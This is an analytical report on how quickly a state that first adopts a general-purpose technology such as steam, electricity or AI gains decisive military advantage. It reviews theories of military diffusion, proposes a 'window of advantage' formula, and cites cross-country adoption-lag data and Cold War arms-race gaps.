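# How quickly a first adopter turns a general-purpose technology into decisive military advantage

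## What decisive advantage means and how its speed can be measured

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses in most activities, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies and organisations adapt to it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many scholars expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them. Steam power, electricity and computers each changed how armed forces move, communicate and fight. A state that adopts such a technology before its rivals may therefore gain a military advantage over them, in the extreme case one large enough to dictate terms. How long that takes, and how soon the rivals catch up, matters to both military historians and people making AI policy today.

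People who disagree about how quickly a first adopter gains a decisive military advantage often define "first" and "decisive" differently, and choose different events as the start and end of the period they measure.

### General-purpose technologies

The three features in the definition come from economists who study long-run growth. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply them to armed forces and use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the broad, slow change that follows a general-purpose technology.

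The steam engine has all three features. In the eighteenth century it did one job, pumping water out of flooded mines. The preprint of *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) points out that it became a general source of power for factories, railways and naval ships only in the early nineteenth century. Continual improvement of the engine made these later uses possible, and their range is what economists mean by wide use. Each new use also required complementary changes. A mill needed shafts and belts to carry power from one central engine to its machines, a railway needed track, and a steam navy needed coal depots and men who could keep an engine running.

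Wide use covers both how many different jobs a technology can do and how many industries and people use it. Screws are used in nearly every industry but do only one job, fastening things together, so they do not qualify. Complementary change means reorganizing work around the technology, beyond just gaining a cheaper input. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came only after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

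The submarine is a good contrast to electricity because it reached navies in the same period and disrupted war at least as much. Ding and Dafoe grant that it had some complementarities with advances in weapons and underwater propulsion, but they deny that it was general-purpose because it had few uses and limited room for continual improvement. The point about improvement is open to doubt, since nuclear propulsion and ballistic missiles later turned the submarine into a very different weapon. But its narrow range of uses is enough to show that it was not general-purpose, since it never powered factories as electricity did.

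Scholars disagree, however, about which technologies are general-purpose. Some include aircraft. Ding and Dafoe do not, because aircraft propulsion has a limited variety and range of applications, and they cite a survey of published lists in which aircraft never appeared. Other lists include ways of organising work and knowledge rather than only machines. For example, the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

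### Inventor, first user, first adopter

The first adopter is the state that first puts a technology to wide use, and it need not be the inventor. For example, the United States and Japan built on initial British experience with aircraft carriers, a narrow technology, and used them to much greater effect, according to Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part I*. The developer and first adopter can also differ within a single economy. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed semiconductors largely for telecommunications, but makers of computers and hearing aids adopted them long before the telephone network did.

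Being the first to use a technology in battle doesn't count as adoption either. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio) in combat in 1904, during its war with Japan. But its electrical industry was weak, and it never used electricity across its forces as fully as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe therefore don't count buying a single dynamo, an electric generator, as successful adoption. Their standard is sensible, but somebody has to choose the threshold for "wide use", and two historians who choose different thresholds can date the same adoption many years apart.

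### What "decisive" means

A battlefield victory is one force's defeat of another in a battle or a campaign. Military superiority is a standing relation between two forces, and a state can hold it for decades without a war. A stronger state has political dominance when its rivals do what it wants on matters they would otherwise contest. Neither battlefield victory nor military superiority guarantees political dominance.

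*Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008), written at the US Army War College, examines the gap between battlefield results and political outcomes. It separates tactical victory (the battle), operational victory (the campaign) and strategic victory (the war). Observers can measure the first two by casualties, ground and prisoners, and they mostly agree on the result. Strategic victory is a political condition, and Bartholomees considers it an assessment rather than a fact. In 1991 the American-led coalition routed Iraq's army, but Saddam Hussein could claim to have won because his regime survived, which by then was his objective. In 1973 Israeli forces cut off one of two attacking Egyptian armies and could have destroyed it. President Anwar Sadat could still present the war at home as a success, because his troops had crossed the Suez Canal and still held ground on the far side.

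Bartholomees also rates achievement, meaning how well a state carried out its strategy, separately from decisiveness, meaning how far the war resolved the political issues behind it. The First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918, but people later judged it only a military success that left the underlying disputes unresolved or worse. A victory that breaks the winner's economy, army or society is useless, and nobody will credit a state with strategic success if it can hold its gains for only weeks or months. *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (Gray, 2002) adds "strategic success" and "strategic advantage" as lesser outcomes that can serve a government's goals well enough.

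In this report, a decisive advantage is a military edge large enough for a state to impose terms on a major rival with losses and expense it is willing to accept. A state can have this capacity without using it. Whether an edge is decisive also depends on the terms. The 1991 coalition's edge was large enough to force Iraq out of Kuwait, but the casualty ratios from that one campaign don't show whether the coalition could have replaced the Iraqi government with losses and expense its members would have accepted.

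Writers on advanced AI often use "decisive advantage" to mean something much bigger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The superiority required depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A state could hold a decisive advantage over one major rival and still be far from dominating the world.

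Two kinds of AI come up in that debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it more loosely as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. It compares this doctrine with two rival views: that humanity will lose control of such systems, and that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order.

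CNAS distinguishes having AGI from gaining power through it. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work at all. The same is true of steam and electricity, so each stage between a working machine and a signed settlement needs its own date.

### From invention to settlement

1. **Invention.** Somebody builds a working version.
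2. **Access.** A state can obtain and run a version good enough for the military work in question, whether it invented, bought, copied or stole it.
3. **First military use.** Some unit uses the technology in the field.
4. **Wide adoption.** Units across the armed forces have the technology, train with it and have reorganised around it.
5. **Victory.** Those forces win battles and campaigns, or the rival concedes because it expects to lose them.
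6. **Settlement.** The rival accepts terms, and the terms hold.

Conversion time runs from access to wide adoption. The time needed to use an advantage runs from wide adoption to settlement, and it can be long because an enemy may fight on after losing his army. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz, whom Bartholomees quotes, counted a victory complete only when the enemy had lost more material strength than the winner, lost morale, and openly admitted both by giving up his intentions.

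Claims about speed often cover only part of this sequence. A campaign won in six weeks may depend on decades of preparation. A laboratory that reaches a capability six months before its competitor has a six-month lead at the access stage, but how much of that lead remains by the time of wide adoption depends on the two armed forces.

The lead is the time between the leader gaining access to a technology and a follower gaining access to an equivalent. For AI, the natural measure is access to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. One way for followers to shorten the lead is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Another is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

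### The window of advantage

What matters for power is the period in which the leader has the capability in the field and the follower does not. Call it the window:

**window = lead + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time**

This framing is the report's own, and none of the works named above uses it. Time is measured from when the leader gains access to the technology. The leader's forces reach wide adoption after the leader's conversion time. The follower's forces reach it after the length of the lead plus the follower's conversion time. The window is the follower's adoption date minus the leader's. If the window is negative, the follower fields the technology widely before the leader does.

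The figures below are illustrative and come from no data.

| Case | Lead | Leader's conversion | Follower's conversion | Leader fields at | Follower fields at | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conversion | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years | year 3 | year 3.5 | 6 months |
| Equal but very slow | 6 months | 20 years | 20 years | year 20 | year 20.5 | 6 months |
| Follower copies finished solutions | 6 months | 3 years | 1 year | year 3 | year 1.5 | −18 months |
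| Follower converts slowly | 6 months | 3 years | 6 years | year 3 | year 6.5 | 3.5 years |

A lead of a few months can matter even if armed forces take years or decades to absorb anything new. The first two rows show that if both sides are equally slow, the delay postpones the leader's window of advantage but does not shorten it.

When the two sides convert the technology at different speeds, the initial lead can be reversed or extended. In the third row, the leader spends three years finding out which equipment, training and organisation work, while the follower waits for usable answers and copies them in one year. The leader then fields the technology eighteen months after the follower, despite starting six months earlier. In the fourth row, the follower has the same technology but lacks, for example, the engineers or the industry to spread it, and the leader's advantage grows from half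 a year to three and a half years. When conversion is long and the lead is short, a small difference in conversion time is enough to reverse the order. If the leader takes three years to convert and starts six months ahead, a follower that needs 20 percent less time saves about seven months and fields first by roughly five weeks.

Scholars disagree about general-purpose technologies partly because they focus on different terms of this sum. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, suggests that commercially driven AI could diffuse quickly and make first-mover advantages harder to keep. The first adopter's lead would then be short, and followers might convert quickly. Ding and Dafoe expect conversion to be slow everywhere, but slower in states without a strong civilian industry in the technology. Both views could be right if access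 spreads quickly while conversion remains unequal.

A window gives the leader a decisive advantage only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to use it and the leader's edge is large enough. Suppose the campaign and the settlement together take one year. The window is then six months too short in the equal-conversion case and two and a half years longer than needed in the slow-follower case. If the lead and the leader's conversion time stay the same, the window is long enough only when the follower takes more than three and a half years to convert.

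The formula omits the size of the edge, and no length of window makes up for an edge that is too small. For example, a rival with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, may be able to refuse terms however long it stays behind in everything else. The formula also omits preventive war. A rival that expects to be weaker later may attack before the leader has fielded anything.

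The formula is harder to apply to technologies that keep improving, because it assumes a fixed capability that each side adopts on a single date. By the time the follower has copied one version, the leader may be fielding the next, so each version has its own lead, conversion times and window. The same subtraction works for a single application, such as radio jamming, using that application's dates. If the leader fields each new version before the follower has copied the previous one, the windows join into one long period of advantage, though the leader's edge at any moment may be no larger than the gap between two successive versions.

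## Theories of how armed forces adopt and copy new technology

Political scientists disagree about what determines the first adopter's lead and the two conversion times. Some expect rivals to copy whatever wins wars, because those rivals fear losing the next one. Others think a shortage of money, a rigid organisation, missing engineering skills or poor tactics will hold the copier back. Most of these theories come from studies of single weapons or of models for organising a whole army, and scholars also disagree about extending them to general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity or AI.

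### Fear of defeat

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), starts from the premise that no world government can protect states from one another. A state that fights with worse methods than its rivals risks defeat, so governments study the winners and copy them. Waltz concluded that the weapons of the leading powers come to "look much the same all over the world". *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) quotes this line and argues against it. Copying should also cost less than inventing, because the follower saves on research, avoids the leader's dead ends and can spend the savings on a better version. If this is right, followers turn a technology into military advantage faster than leaders do, so the first adopter has little time to use its lead and a follower may even gain the advantage first.

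In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos argues that states copy the military model with the best record in war, and that they copy it faster and more fully the more threatened they are. He tested this on South America. Prussia had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with conscripts, trained reserves and a general staff that planned for war in peacetime. Chile hired German officers in the mid-1880s to rebuild its army on these lines. Argentina, Chile's rival, followed around 1900, and Brazil, which faced less danger, took longer. Argentina still lagged about fifteen years behind a neighbour it feared, so even when competition forces a state to imitate, the first adopter can keep its lead long enough to fight a war.

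Gilli and Gilli object that scholars in this tradition treat a state's wish to copy as if it guaranteed success. They also ask why any state would pay for innovation if it could simply wait and copy. That question is easy to answer, because a state that waits is weaker until its copy is ready. The first objection is harder to answer, and proponents of the rival theories all take it seriously.

### Money and organisation

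Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state copies a military innovation depends on its "adoption capacity", the money and organisational ability needed to take it up. An innovation requires more money if each unit is expensive, and less if commercial industry already makes the underlying technology. It requires more organisational ability the more it disrupts what an armed force sees as its main task, or threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

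Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour states that are already rich and strong, while cheap ones that require reorganisation favour younger and more flexible forces and can change the ranking of powers. If an innovation is expensive and also requires major reorganisation, few states can follow, and the first adopter has a long time to use its advantage.

Aircraft carriers make both demands. As Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy was the world's best user of battleships when it invented the carrier in 1918, and it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for its guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Britain gained no advantage from its lead because its own navy took too long to adapt to the carrier.

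Later followers knew the best use of a carrier but still found carrier warfare hard to adopt. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. The Chinese navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent when Horowitz wrote in 2018. Running the ship, launching and recovering its aircraft, and coordinating with the rest of the fleet are hard to learn together, even for a rich state.

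Horowitz's theory risks being circular. Organisational ability is hard to observe until a force has tried to adopt something, so an analyst can explain any failure afterwards by saying the force lacked that ability. Horowitz concedes a similar risk in arguments about military culture. He also identifies some signs that are visible in advance. Forces should adapt more easily if they spend heavily on research, are younger and define their main task broadly. An analyst can use these signs to rank forces by likely speed, but not to estimate how many years each will need.

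### Machines too complex to copy

Horowitz thought that copying a particular piece of hardware was usually not the difficult part of adopting new technology. Gilli and Gilli disagree about the most advanced weapons. They argue that imitation has an advantage over innovation only if the copier can easily build the industry it needs and acquire the inventor's know-how.

Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905, most of Japan's warships were British-built. The Japanese bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 Japan could commission two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

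Weapons have become far more complicated since the 1930s. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. In a modern jet engine, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre around a rotating part can matter.

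Engineers learn to avoid such faults through years of design, testing and production. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can do it but have never fully written it down, and it is spread across large teams. A spy who steals the drawings therefore gets only part of what the builder knows. Mauro Gilli added in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to produce certain materials, or fail to explain how the parts fit together.

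Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with a uniform battery of heavy guns that made earlier battleships obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, *Nassau*, less than three years later, in October 1909, despite what Gilli and Gilli call significant inhibiting factors.

China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much worse, even though China had large inflows of foreign investment, access to foreign technology through trade, and an extensive cyber espionage programme. They chose China because, if globalisation and hacking speed up copying, it should have been an easy case. According to Mauro Gilli, by 2019 China had been working on the relevant type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones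 still exploded in ground tests.

If the article is right, the lead can last decades before the follower's armed forces have anything to convert to. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), published in the magazine The Diplomat, Robert Farley took the article to imply that first-mover advantages in military technology may be growing.

The comparison supports a narrower claim. The two cases differ in the kind of weapon as well as the date, and Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. Gilli and Gilli themselves say, in an analysis for the NATO Defense College, that ships and aircraft meant for contested environments are the hardest systems to imitate. The comparison also ends in 2018, with the Chinese programme still under way, so it cannot show how long the gap would last.

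In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Farley argues that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical barriers alone are not high enough to prevent it. Farley adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a state can acquire a weapon it could never build.

A rival may also be able to counter a weapon without matching it. Gady raised this objection with the brothers, saying that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the newest American carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but pointed out that China was also building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which suggests that Beijing did not think missiles were enough. Missiles can keep a carrier away from China's coast but cannot replace one in operations on the other side of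 the world.

He was less convincing on drones. He told Gady that earlier predictions of cheap drones spreading widely looked "surreal" by 2019, because reliable drones were hard to develop and basic countermeasures could defeat them. From 2022, Russia and Ukraine used cheap drones against each other in enormous numbers. The complexity argument works for weapons that must outperform the enemy's best, but not for those that only need to be good enough and numerous.

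### Tactics over equipment

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than what equipment it has. By the last years of the First World War, firepower could destroy any force that moved in the open. Armies survived by using what Biddle calls the modern system of force employment. Attackers advance in small, dispersed groups that use cover and coordinate with artillery to suppress the defenders. Defenders spread their positions in depth and hold reserves behind them. Each improvement in enemy weapons increases the losses of an army that does this badly, but has relatively little effect on one that does it well, because most of its forces are hidden or out of reach.

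In two of his cases, the outcome was not what one would expect from the attacker's equipment. In spring 1918, German infantry and artillery broke through British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British attacked with heavy bombers and more than a thousand tanks but could not break through a deep German defence.

A technological lead produces a large advantage only against an enemy who cannot use the modern system, which is how Biddle explains the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War. How quickly an army turns new technology into advantage therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to train junior leaders and trust them to act on their own. Some governments may never allow this independence because they fear their own officers.

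Biddle's theory concerns conventional war on land, where the ground offers cover. Gilli and Gilli take their evidence from the sea and the air, where cover is scarcer and a better sensor or engine matters more. Both theories can be right in their own settings, and both would apply to a technology used on land, at sea and in the air.

### Whether commercial technology narrows the gap

Steam engines, generators and computers all had civilian markets, whereas stealth has none. Daniel Drezner argued in 2019, in a passage quoted by Ding and Dafoe, that general-purpose technology "has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". By prestige technology he meant projects such as space exploration, which have higher fixed costs and depend more on governments. Private firms in many countries compete for the same customers and copy one another, so no government can keep a commercial technology to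 itself for long. Horowitz gives the example of railways. Merchants' demand for fast shipping helped speed the building of dense rail networks around the world, which made it hard for any one country to keep a military advantage in rail transport.

He adds that training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power but running it takes far less, and that developers publish their tools, as Google did in 2015 with TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems. This lowers the barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe, at least to obtaining the technology. A copied model file works exactly as the original does, unlike a stolen engine drawing, which leaves out much of what the engineers know. Armed forces still need that tacit knowledge to train the next model and to fit the copied one into weapons and headquarters.

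Horowitz expects that, if leads in military AI are hard to keep, rivals will field systems of similar quality and compete on numbers, training and plans. But he gives equal space to the opposite scenario, in which leads last. Software that coordinates a whole battle may have no civilian counterpart, and military image recognition needs protection from hacking and deception that a shopping app does not. Computing costs might also exclude all but the wealthiest countries and companies. His forecast that rivals will field similar systems therefore holds only if the most important military uses of AI stay close to civilian ones.

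Ding and Dafoe also start from the civilian origin of these technologies but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect the effects to be broad, because a technology such as the computer improves targeting, logistics, codebreaking and much else. They expect some of the effects to be indirect, through factories that produce more and better weapons. They cite Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that economically more productive states fought more effectively. They expect the largest effects to come late, after the complementary changes that such technologies need.

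Their main hypothesis, which their preprint calls "industrial dependency", is that a general-purpose technology most benefits armed forces with a strong industry behind them. Civilian uses of such a technology far outnumber military ones, so civilian firms set its standards, train most of its engineers and drive its improvement. A force with a strong industry can draw on all this for every application, while a force without one may manage a few impressive applications and then run out of technicians and suppliers, as they argue happened to Russia with electricity. If the strongest armed forces also have the strongest industries, a general-purpose technology will reinforce the existing ranking of powers.

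For AI, Ding and Dafoe therefore care less about star researchers than about a large pool of engineers who can adapt general models to particular military jobs. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's schedule, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow period could last until around the 2050s.

That date deserves little weight because it rests on a single historical case, a limit they acknowledge. They also name autonomy as a difference between some AI systems and electricity. Unlike a generator, which could not help rewire the factory that bought it, an AI system might do part of the work of installing AI.

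### Owning one or using it everywhere

Part of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "adoption". When Horowitz and Drezner predict levelling, they are mostly talking about how soon other countries can get the technology. Ding and Dafoe are talking about how soon a force uses it throughout, so a single dynamo would not count as adoption in their sense.

A country can have a technology for decades and still use it much less than its rival does. The United States and Japan both had personal computers long before 2000, yet Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many per person between 2000 and 2005. Similarly, suppose two armies license the same image-recognition model in the same month. One runs it at a single intelligence headquarters, while the other gives it to every brigade, with trained operators and the necessary data links. The first army may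 be several years behind the second in spreading the model through its forces, but a comparison of which armies have the model would show no gap.

Horowitz would also expect that second gap, since his theory is about why forces with access to the same technology turn it into military advantage at different speeds. He thinks the main cause is the armed force's money and organisation, while Ding and Dafoe think it is the civilian economy behind the force.

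### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding extended the argument from armies to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, wherever the invention came from. The usual account, which he calls the "leading sector" view, is that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its time. For Ding, the key institution is "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. In nineteenth-century Britain this included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science.

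*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), describes Ding's cases. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. On the leading-sector view, Japan's dominance of consumer electronics in the 1980s should have led it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy. For the same reason, he judges the United States better placed than China to spread AI.

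The reviewers accept much of Ding's history but question how useful his theory is. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides the present. Ding replies that researchers have begun to measure this early, for example by counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want him to specify beforehand which training systems will work, because inferring this from the countries that succeeded is circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify the configurations, but maintains that their function has always been to widen the supply of engineers.

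David Kang instead attributes Japan's failure to its population, which was far too small for its economy to match America's, whatever it did with computers. China has about four times the American population and could draw level with a quarter of American output per person. Ding answers that Japan came close enough for its failure to need explaining, since in the early 1990s its economy reached 71 percent of the size of the American one and its output per person about 85 percent of the American level. He adds that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also consumes resources. This is a fair defence of the Japanese case, but Kang's worry about China remains, because a very large economy that spreads a technology less thoroughly than its rival may still be able to equip more units with it.

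The book is about economic leadership, so it covers only part of the military question. But if Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces depend on civilian industry, the book implies that training and education policy partly determines how long the follower takes to convert the technology into military power, years before anyone fields a weapon. Drezner infers from the book that shifts in power begin decades before they become visible, too early for most politicians to care. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case, because it could drive its own spread by replacing workers. If so, a shortage of engineers would matter less than it did for electricity.

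### Telling the theories apart

| Theory | Lead | Conversion | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz and Resende-Santos | Short if the follower feels threatened | Fast for threatened followers | The most threatened states copy first, whatever their industry |
| Horowitz's adoption capacity | Longer if the hardware is costly | Slow where change threatens senior officers | Rich but rigid forces fall behind poorer, more flexible ones |
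| Gilli and Gilli | Long for the most complex weapons | Cannot begin until the copy works | Well-funded copiers with stolen designs still fail |
| Biddle | Matters little by itself | As long as it takes to learn the tactics | Well-trained forces hold out against better-equipped ones |
| The levelling argument | Short for commercial technology | Similar across countries | Gaps in actual use shrink soon after gaps in access do |
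| Ding and Dafoe | May be short | Slow everywhere, slower without civilian industry | Forces with equal access but weaker industries lag in most applications |

Many well-known cases fit several rows. Germany, which matched the *Dreadnought* quickly, was a threatened rival, a rich state and an industrial power in an age of simpler machines. It also had one of the world's strongest electrical industries, which mattered because the dreadnought's long-range gunnery relied on electrical communications and range finders. No one can tell from that case which of these factors explains Germany's speed.

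Cases in which the theories predict different things are more useful. For example, comparing applications within a single armed force can test Horowitz's theory against Ding and Dafoe's. Resistance from senior officers should delay only the applications that threaten them, so Horowitz expects software that sorts drone video to spread more easily than swarms of cheap aircraft that would displace pilots. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a weak civilian industry should slow both, along with nearly everything else that uses the technology.

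Even a theory that passed such tests would leave out the quantities that determine the window. All six theories predict who will be faster, but none predicts by how many years. A follower that took six months longer than the leader to convert the technology and one that took ten years longer would both confirm the same theory. The theories also provide little basis for estimating how large an edge each year of delay gives the leader.

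## Adoption lags measured across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of how long technologies take to spread across countries. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, it found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. A 2008 draft of the paper put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Armed forces came to depend on most of the 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, trucks, aircraft, telephones, electricity and computers, although none of them is a weapon.

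### How economists estimate an adoption date

For many countries nobody recorded when a technology first came into use, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of a curve. They model the logarithm of the amount in use, such as steamship tonnage, as the sum of national income, a steady trend and a term that depends on ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. That term climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Between the fifth and tenth years after adoption ln(t − T) rises by 0.69, but between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth it rises by less than 0.1. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore suggests recent adoption. A separate constant for each country accounts for the height of its curve, which mostly reflects how much of the technology the country uses.

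For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Comin and Hobijn measure the lag from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, so even the United States took 25 years to adopt them.

Such an estimate can be a poor guide to military capability, as the Japanese date shows. In 1905, four years after Japan's estimated adoption of steam shipping, its mostly British-built steam warships destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. A government that buys its best equipment abroad can have a modern navy long before the country has a modern merchant fleet.

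The method also fails often. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but in 394 of them the estimate implied adoption more than ten years before the invention. They discarded these and a few imprecise estimates, which left 836. Causes of failure included noisy data, series that began long after adoption, and civil war or decolonisation in African countries, which had disrupted the curve. Even among the estimates they kept, the model explains only 14 percent of the variation in Japan's merchant tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed nearly the whole fleet. The average lag is therefore weighted towards places where a technology spread smoothly, which makes it harder to apply to war.

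### Newer technologies arrive sooner

In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years, on average, to reach countries. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before digital technology.

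Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results, including how intensively developing economies use each technology relative to advanced ones.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Intensity in developing economies (advanced = 100%) |
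|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries shrank as the average lag fell. Fink and colleagues fit separate trends for the two groups. For a technology invented in 1820, their equations imply a typical lag of 39 years in advanced economies and more than 90 in developing ones. For one invented in 1900, the figures are about 23 and 35 years, and the two trend lines meet for technologies invented around 1980. After 1990 the advanced economies seem to pull ahead again, but that result rests on twelve observations for the advanced group, and Fink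 and colleagues advise caution.

Generative AI reached countries even faster. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*.

In another analysis, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly a country adopted a technology depended most on its human capital (roughly, the education and skills of its people), its type of government, its openness to trade, and whether it had already adopted the technology's predecessors. The importance of human capital fits Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers, and the importance of earlier technologies fits Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on existing industry. None of the four factors measures military threat, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether fear of defeat speeds up copying.

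### Why intensity matters more than arrival

A country can get a technology soon after its invention and still use it little. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) measured arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, arrival dates converged across countries while intensity of use diverged. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. These figures already adjust for poorer countries buying less of everything, so the gap in actual quantities is larger. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that, for a typical technology, adoption levels vary across countries about five times as much as income per person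 does.

Intensity of use is a better proxy than arrival date for military conversion, which is complete only when the technology is widely used. An arrival date does not distinguish a country with one telephone exchange in the capital from a country with a line to every town, a difference that matters to an army trying to mobilise. In their earlier *Technology Diffusion* (2014), Comin and Mestieri judged country-level arrival data most useful up to about the beginning of the twentieth century, for much the same reason.

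Researchers can also express intensity of use as a "usage lag", the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Vietnam's personal computer use in 1994 matched that of the United States in 1980, a lag of 14 years. The usage lag is the nearest civilian equivalent to the window of advantage, because it combines late arrival with slow spread. But it is a national figure, and an army can be well ahead of or behind its country's economy.

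The last two rows of the table appear to break the pattern, and Fink and colleagues take them as a sign that digital technology is closing the gap in use. I give this little weight.

The mobile network figures measure access more than use, because they count everyone who lives within range of a signal. Where the data count machines or users, as with personal computers and the internet, developing economies remain at about half the intensity of advanced ones.

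### Gaps between rival great powers

Average lags of decades seem inconsistent with the arms races of the Cold War, in which the second state was often only months behind the first. Bostrom lists such races in *Superintelligence* to judge how far ahead of its nearest competitor a leading project is likely to be. The table covers the main ones, using the dates of the tests and flights themselves, which may differ slightly from his.

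| Capability | First state | Second state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, first successful long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
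| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

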